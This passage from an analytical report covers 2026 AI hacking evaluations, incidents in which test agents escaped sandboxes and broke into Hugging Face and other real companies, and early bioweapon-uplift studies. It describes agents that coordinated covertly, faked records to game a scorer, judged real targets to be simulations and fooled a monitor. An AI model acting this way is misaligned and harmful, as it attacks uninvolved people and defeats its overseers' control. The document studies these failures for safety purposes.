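Each version had ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. If both versions had the same success rate of just under half, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, is better evidence of improvement. AISI concluded that a developer can change the estimate of what the best models can do without releasing a new model.

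Zero Energy was a much harder test. The earlier networks had contained a weak route that the designers had planted for models to find. Zero Energy had stronger protection and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, reviewed the design. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

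GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429. (These are medians. News stories tended to give GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.)

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. Testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls a head start. The institute reports GPT-6 Astra's success rate only for completed runs. If any run stopped because the model was stuck, the true rate was lower.

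The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these. A company that monitors its network would have had most of a day to notice the intruder. The April tests also didn't penalize models for setting off alarms, so the models had no incentive to avoid detection.

The number of runs can also be misleading. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22 per cent, though even that many failures would leave an alarming result. But all 12 attempts were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about other networks, just as the red team's results at Frankfurt airport are much weaker evidence about other airports.

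### From scores to risk ratings

Developers use such results to decide how cautious to be with a model. OpenAI rates hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, and its rating of "Critical", which is above "High", can apply in either of two cases:

- The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- The model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

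In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the model having reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not claim that the model had reached that level, but it delayed the release anyway. A developer that waited for proof might get it only after attackers also had the model.

In November OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating, and the institute said its results for both Astra models supported that rating. The Zero Energy result fits the second case fairly well, apart from the missing defenders and the extra access. Evidence for the first case is more mixed. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, describes tests on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 per cent of the challenges Irregular classed as hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model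 solved any in the top class, "elite".

Neither case shows whether anyone intends to use the model for an attack, or whether its safeguards would stop them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* makes a similar point about an earlier model. Irregular tested that model without the protections used in the public version, so the results do not directly measure real-world misuse.

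### The attacks

The best-known early case came from Anthropic's own records. In November 2025 the company published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about an operation it had detected that September. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group, which had used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for others to check its account.

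No model that the institute tested before April 2026 could complete The Last Ones. Those failures were not a good reason for reassurance in 2025, because the attackers could use a model that was unable to finish alone and supply the missing judgement themselves.

A year later, on 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining automated tools, originally made for red teams, with either cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or illicitly resold access to other models. The most prominent of these tools had reportedly played a part in a breach at the European Commission in October. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

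The agency wrote that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that attackers could already have obtained everything the tools gave them. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than those by people without such tools. They were also noisy and easy to detect, and standard security practice could have prevented nearly all of them.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month that spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. That is about 52 a day, more than seven times the spring rate. On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

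### Whether attacks really increased

The British reports seem at first to contradict each other about when attacks rose. On 22 September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the position was much the same in early November. Three weeks later the agency dated a marked rise in attacks to September.

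Delay may be part of the explanation, since organisations can take weeks to discover and report a breach. The earlier statements were also about whether exploitation had risen to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, whereas the attacks officials later described exploited old weaknesses.

Better detection could also make AI-assisted attacks appear to rise. Suppose 100 attacks a month involve AI and investigators recognise 20 of them. If they learn what to look for and recognise 60, the count triples even though the number of attacks hasn't changed. This is plausible here because the tools are noisy and investigators had been expecting them since at least the summer. Some attackers may also have switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. In that case AI-assisted attacks would rise while the total stayed the same.

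Neither explanation works well for Japan, whose figures cover all breaches by unauthorised access, whether or not anyone noticed that AI was used. But a single breach at a company that stores data for many others can produce many reports, and there is little evidence that AI was involved in most of the breaches. Nippon.com says only that many are thought to involve it.

Security companies see attacks directly, but they have an interest in describing the danger as large. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some were struggling to keep up and blamed AI, while others disagreed. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI-assisted attacks increased, but it is too weak to show by how much, or how many would have happened without AI.

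### What forecasters had expected

The NCSC published forecasts about AI well before the rise, in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint alert. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, gave his own warning in September. The agency's head, Richard Horne, gave two forecasts in November, one reported in ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026).

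| Date | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI would increase the number and impact of attacks within two years | The NCSC dated a marked rise to September 2026, eight months after that period |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 | Models had managed one on a practice network, but the NCSC described simpler attacks in the real world |
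| June 2026 | AI would transform attack and defence in "months", not years | The reported rise began about three months later |
| September 2026 | AI-assisted attacks would probably grow | The reported rise began that month |
| November 2026 | Britain faced a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise within months | A rise was already under way |
| November 2026 | AI attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure were likely by 2028 | The FBI reported campaigns against such targets elsewhere from October |

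These forecasts correctly identified the kind of event, but most were too vague to deserve much credit. The June alert gave neither a number nor a date, so almost nothing could have proved it wrong. The forecasts for November came so late that they were closer to descriptions than predictions.

The assessments were better at predicting the type of attacker. The 2024 assessment expected AI to make hacking easier for novice criminals, and the 2025 assessment expected AI tools to spread to a wider range of states and other groups. Both are consistent with what the NCSC and the FBI described in 2026. Anyone who extrapolated from Anthropic's report alone would have expected skilled state spies using a leading model. Anthropic found that case because it could see what its customers were doing. Nobody can monitor an open model running on an attacker's own computer in the same way, so attacks using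 open models may have gone unnoticed in 2025.

Evaluators also made projections about ability, which are easier to score. They measured the length of the tasks that a model could complete with an 80 per cent success rate, based on how long the tasks would take a human expert. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then surpassed even the revised trend, so both projections had underestimated the pace.

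### Strong models in tests and cheap ones in attacks

The Zero Energy test measured whether the strongest available model could find an unplanned route through a well-protected network. Most attackers in the autumn of 2026 used weaker models against poorly protected networks. The path through the network in the institute's older, easier test was therefore closer to those in the real attacks. In April the institute had warned that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks, and recommended software updates, access controls and other basics. The NCSC gave much the same advice in November.

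Evaluators should still test the strongest models. AISI found that the best open models in mid-2026 performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so on this estimate open models would have matched it between early August and early November. The reported rise in attacks began in September, within that period.

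That match may be a coincidence. The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, so they may not have needed a model as good as Mythos Preview, and the new automated tools may have mattered more than the models. But evaluators can use the lag to make a testable forecast. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if the lag holds, open models should reach its level between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Users can remove the safeguards from open models, so a test without safeguards would be a more realistic guide to what attackers could do.

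A test on a practice network cannot show how likely an attack is, for the same reason that covert tests of airport checkpoints could not. But cost is a clue, because attackers can make more attempts when each one is cheap. At $168 per attempt, an attacker could try 1,000 networks for $168,000. If one attempt in 100 worked, each success would cost $16,800. Some criminals could afford that, but they would need a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards.

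Ability can also exist for some time before many people misuse it. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* described sceptics who thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking tests. GPT-5.5 had indeed matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, but this could equally mean that both models were dangerous. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking ability was increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer cannot avoid creating it just by leaving hacking out of a model's training.

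### Who acted on the tests

Developers acted faster on these results than British ministers did on the Cygnus report. Anthropic responded to Mythos Preview's abilities with a programme worth over $100 million to secure important software. OpenAI delayed Astra and strengthened its protections against misuse. A few days after announcing the delay, it gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many defenders had complained that the leading models refused to help them, which shows that safeguards against attackers can also hinder legitimate security work.

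The UK government ran weekly sessions in which staff used the latest models to look for flaws in its own public code. It warned that a model that scores highly in an artificial test will not necessarily find and fix real flaws, and the sessions were a way to check this. Software makers were also fixing flaws unusually quickly. Horne said that large companies were correcting hundreds in a single update, and that developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in one month.

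Most of this effort went into flaws in software, but the attackers that autumn got in through weaknesses that individual organisations had left open for years. Restrictions on the strongest models did not affect people using open models. The work may still have prevented other attacks, which the NCSC's account would not include.

Alongside the December results, the NCSC issued a further call to action, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It addressed all organisations, including those that had not followed the agency's advice on the basics. Thousands of organisations have to update their own systems, whereas an evaluator who wants a model delayed only has to persuade a few developers.

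## Break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026

Hacking tests are safe only if the model under test cannot attack real computers. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta attacked real computers during tests and broke into organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The known damage was small, so these events are the closest thing AI developers have to the near misses of aviation and nuclear power.

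### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, a model must use one specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own. Each agent ran in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) and was not supposed to use the internet or contact other agents.

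About 1,200 of the agents made contact anyway. They left messages in an internal store of software packages that all the sandboxes could reach, and they also used it to get onto the internet. By 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July one agent found working login details, exposed on the public internet, for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The next day agents broke into the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack.

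These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for METR, which evaluates AI models. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The agents were trying to cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, and submitting them would have earned full marks. But some agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this,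 so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents looking up solutions online as a primary cause, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so most seem to have had both motives. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

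According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had altered its public models or data. OpenAI adds that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI counted four compromised accounts on four outside services. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster on 19 July.

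The attack on Hugging Face ended before OpenAI noticed it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion, locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had published an account of an attack by an AI system it could not identify.

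Hugging Face tried to investigate by analysing more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It used an open model on its own computers instead.

METR's inquiry also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. According to The Decoder, METR believes a full investigation should answer both questions and could take weeks or months.

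### The other incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later, and the company reported a fourth incident in September. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) covers Meta's announcement on 5 August. Google's incident happened in May but became public only in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. Irregular, which has also tested OpenAI's models, made the mistake that gave Google's and Meta's models internet access during their tests.

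AISI also had an incident. Unlike the others, it had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, according to its *Incident Report*.

| Model | Date of incident | Why it could reach the internet | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Agents got through the containment | Broke into Hugging Face, other services and OpenAI's own network |
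| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January 2026 | Configuration error | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Disclosed in July 2026 | Configuration error | Copied user data and deleted records at a real company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Disclosed in July 2026 | Configuration error | Published malicious software, which 15 systems installed |
| Anthropic's research model | Disclosed in July 2026 | Configuration error | Broke into an outside system, then stopped |
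| Google's Gemini | May 2026 | Configuration error | Guessed login details for three companies' websites |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Disclosed in August 2026 | Configuration error | Exploited a weakness in another company's system |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by AISI | July 2026 | AISI allowed it | Took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations |

Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but found a real one with a similar name and attacked it in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a similar explanation from a Google executive, who said that Gemini took the three websites to be within the scope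 of its test. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information from the websites.

Mythos 5 caused the most serious of Anthropic's incidents. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python software. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a real security company's database.

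In AISI's test, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it noted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

### What the developers had foreseen

Earlier tests, including AISI's on practice networks, had given good warning that the models could successfully attack a real network, but the agents' teamwork was harder to foresee. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group did things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, however long it ran. For instance, an agent would risk failing its own task so that others could learn how the test worked. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her.

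Evaluators also knew that models were inclined to cheat. In May 2026, two months before the July attack, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* described the kind of behaviour behind it. The report covered models that developers were using in February and March. According to SuanNi's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, it found that agents often cheated to raise their scores, exploited gaps in monitoring, and could start small unauthorised operations, though these would not survive a thorough investigation. URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, says that agents cheated in at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

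The developers did not foresee how severe the misbehavior would be. Anthropic had reported milder versions of the same faults in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with each model to describe its tests and their results. For example, Mythos Preview had searched a computer's memory for users' credentials. But Anthropic acknowledges that its tests before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried a hacking exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether the setting was real.

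Anthropic also had a chance to make Mythos 5 safer. It trained one version partly on impossible tasks, where the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that this made the model lazy, and employees found a version without that training more useful. The second version did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but the difference was within normal variation, so Anthropic released that version, a decision it now calls a mistake.

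Containment was the least well understood of the three. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out by combining several flaws that nobody knew about. The company did have evidence that the sandbox was failing. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since 12 May and had reached the internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package store and caused an outage. OpenAI's security staff closed one route and rebuilt the store, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day.

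OpenAI therefore had its own precursor, but the people who restarted the tests did not have the important part of the finding. Babcock & Wilcox and the nuclear regulator made much the same error after the near miss at Davis-Besse.

OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The system reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts, but it wasn't running on these tests. The claim is plausible but benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI made it after improving the system's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident.

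### The attack as a precursor

A nuclear engineer would begin by asking which barriers had failed and which were left.

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Separation between agents | Failed |
| Block on internet access | Failed |
| Training to stay within the task | Failed in most agents: over 90 per cent of 533 that were active on the board beforehand joined the attack |
| Response to earlier warnings | Failed, because the warning signs did not reach the right people |
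| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Not running |
| Hugging Face's outer defences | Failed |
| Hugging Face's detection and response | Worked after about two days |
| OpenAI's security alerts | Worked six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack |
| Agents warning a human | Never happened |

The table lists only barriers, so it leaves out some of the reasons the attack did little harm. Many agents stopped early for an unknown reason. The rest were looking for information about a test, so they had little reason to damage the models that Hugging Face's customers download. Nobody can tell whether an attempt to do so would have failed.

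A few agents showed restraint. One asked the others whether it could email a researcher to ask for access to some data, and another vetoed the idea because it was social engineering. But both were using systems that agents had already broken into, and Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

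Nuclear engineers would next calculate the conditional probability of a disaster. For the July attack, this would be close to guesswork. Suppose a catastrophe required three more barriers to fail, and each might fail anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is between one in a million and one in eight. Reactor operators can narrow such a range by testing the same pumps for years, but nobody has comparable records for barriers against AI agents.

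The failures would probably not be independent either. When one agent found a way past a barrier, it shared the method with hundreds of others, which used it to attack the next barrier. Monitoring can fail for the same reason as the model's training. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the setting was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

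It is equally unclear how often such incidents begin. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found seven runs in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 69 million. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. An analyst could defend either rate for some purpose, but they differ by a factor of more than five million. Anthropic's rate is low because most of its transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. AISI's rate comes from a hard test with open internet access, and its ten runs were not independent because some agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI also counted attempts, whereas Anthropic counted successful break-ins.

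Even a good estimate would soon be out of date. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, so a rate for one model may be badly wrong for another. There is also no agreed sequence of events leading from an agent pursuing a better test score to a catastrophe, and analysts need one to build an event tree.

### Models that recognise a test

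Unlike a pump, an AI model might perform better during an inspection if it can tell that it is being tested. A good result would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The incidents of 2026 also showed the opposite danger, in which a model behaves worse because it mistakes a real setting for a test.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. In July Anthropic accepted that the model believed this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed other copies of Mythos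 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding events, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. That fits the evidence better than an honest mistake does, but the company admits that its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Anthropic's research model is a more hopeful example because it stopped once it identified its target as real. That may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

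Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and tested its models in it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 per cent and 33 per cent of runs respectively. In every one of those harmful runs, the newer models had correctly written that the setting was simulated.

This makes the 31 per cent hard to interpret. In a real setting, Opus 5 might recognise that the setting is real and do no harm, or it might reason its way to the same mistake as Mythos 5. The simulation can't settle this, because its designers cannot include a real victim. Suppose a model took the setting to be real in 60 of 150 runs and did no serious harm in those 60. By the rule of three, its rate of serious harm in settings it takes to be real could still be as high as about 5 per cent. The result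 also would not show how often the model mistakes a real setting for a fake one.

Training may contribute to the problem. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that guesses "simulation" when in doubt will usually be right. In a small share of its training runs, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the situation was simulated. In one case, it paid for tickets with a colleague's credit card.

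OpenAI's agents knew that they were in a test, and they tried to please an examiner that did not exist. They looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain faked entries, all of them apparently small trials. The agents did little to hide their reasoning, so investigators could read it to learn what they were doing. Evaluators cannot count on this in future, because if developers start to penalise models for what they write in their reasoning, the models may stop writing it down.

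AISI has not yet worked out what its agents took to be real. It says the evidence is mixed.

### Pauses, new rules and a lawsuit

OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on the models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's technical report also lists stronger isolation and regular automated attacks on the company's own defences.

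These measures did not prevent another lapse. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped the work much sooner than it had in July. Its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection.

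Anthropic introduced monitors that stop a test when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and set conditions for outside companies that test its unreleased models. It also agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out its plans. AISI will no longer allow internet access by default and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. Meta promised to give a full account after finishing its investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

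Most of these changes deal with containment, which is the easiest of the three problems to fix. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But useful agents need access to real systems, so developers cannot rely on isolation once a model is in use.

A letter to Meta in August, published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), called for federal standards for testing and containment and a duty to disclose incidents. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In its published account, OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents used flaws that were unknown at the time. But it concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

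### What developers have to report

Governments had begun to require reports of AI incidents before the summer of 2026, but mostly of incidents that had already caused serious harm.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law lists four kinds of incident:

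- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
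- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

Only the last of these covers near misses. The OpenAI incident might qualify, since the agents broke out of their containment and falsified some records. But most of the deception seems to have been aimed at an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether the incident showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, so they probably fall outside the definition, even though Mythos 5 sent malicious software to 15 real systems.

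New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to a rule on near misses. The incidents developers had to report included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

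The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that led to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The act exempts most research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover OpenAI's research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

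A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident also has no effect if nobody looks for incidents. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and only because it was collecting transcripts for METR. It had missed the incident in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts.

Punishment can discourage people from looking for problems. Aviation protects pilots who report their own mistakes, but the new AI laws offer developers no similar protection. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might deter companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their wording and redactions. A lawsuit against the company that disclosed the most detail may add to the deterrent, although Hugging Face would have had good reason to make the attack public anyway.

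Two public collections include less serious events. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, takes submissions from the public and groups news reports by incident. Its definition of an incident includes "near harm" as well as harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds news stories and separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could have caused harm.

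The monitor's entries on Meta fall far short of the reporting that nuclear engineers depend on. On 6 August, the monitor recorded the same event twice, with summaries written by AI. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred but still classifies the event as an incident. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says the model altered another company's systems and harmed its property. Anyone using the monitor to calculate an incident rate would count the event twice and have to choose between two accounts of what the model did.

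## Studies of whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Researchers can compare hacking tests with real attacks, but there is no known epidemic or biological attack that AI helped to cause. That absence is weak reassurance, because by the rule of three, a few years without a case are compatible with a high yearly risk. With no such cases to study, researchers look at individual steps in making a weapon. They try to measure uplift, meaning how much AI helps, usually by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet.

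Making a biological weapon requires knowledge, a workable plan, materials and laboratory skill. Three kinds of study cover different parts of these requirements.

| Kind of study | What happens | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | A model answers hard questions about laboratory work | Whether a person could use the answers |
| Planning trial | People write a plan, with or without AI, and experts grade it | Whether anyone could carry it out |
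| Laboratory trial | People do harmless laboratory tasks, with or without AI | Getting materials, setting up a laboratory and using a weapon |

Knowledge tests are the cheapest kind of study, so developers can run them on every new model. A laboratory trial needs equipment, paid participants and months of work. If scores on knowledge tests predicted what people could do in a laboratory, developers would rarely need the trials. This link between test scores and laboratory results is one of the few predictions that anyone can check, because there is no attack to compare the studies against.

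### Written plans

RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) describes an early red-team study. Teams of experts played malicious groups without state backing and planned an imaginary attack. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

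Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned against treating the finding as conclusive. RAND's study had only 15 small groups, which can differ a good deal in skill, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The groups also used public models, which sometimes refused to help.

In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 using a research version of the model with fewer safeguards. The trial recruited 50 biologists with PhD-level training and 50 students, and graders marked their work out of ten. Compared with participants who had only the internet, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. If the differences were real, the model helped experts more than students, which would matter because the largest later trials have tested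 beginners.

Anthropic argued that developers should go beyond quizzing a model and compare it with the internet in trials with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how the company did this. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, listed no such trial at six other companies, including OpenAI, so it presumably left out older trials.

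In March 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude had helped novices a little, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Plans made with later models seem to contain fewer mistakes. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial of virology plans. Participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete plan. But participants using Opus 4.5, an older model, averaged 5.6. Opus 4.6 was probably not worse than the model it replaced, so a difference of one error may mean very little.

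### Knowledge tests

Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, which cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong but exclude openly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a new AI model, therefore treats a high score as a sign of relevant knowledge, but not as proof that a model could help someone misuse biology from start to finish.

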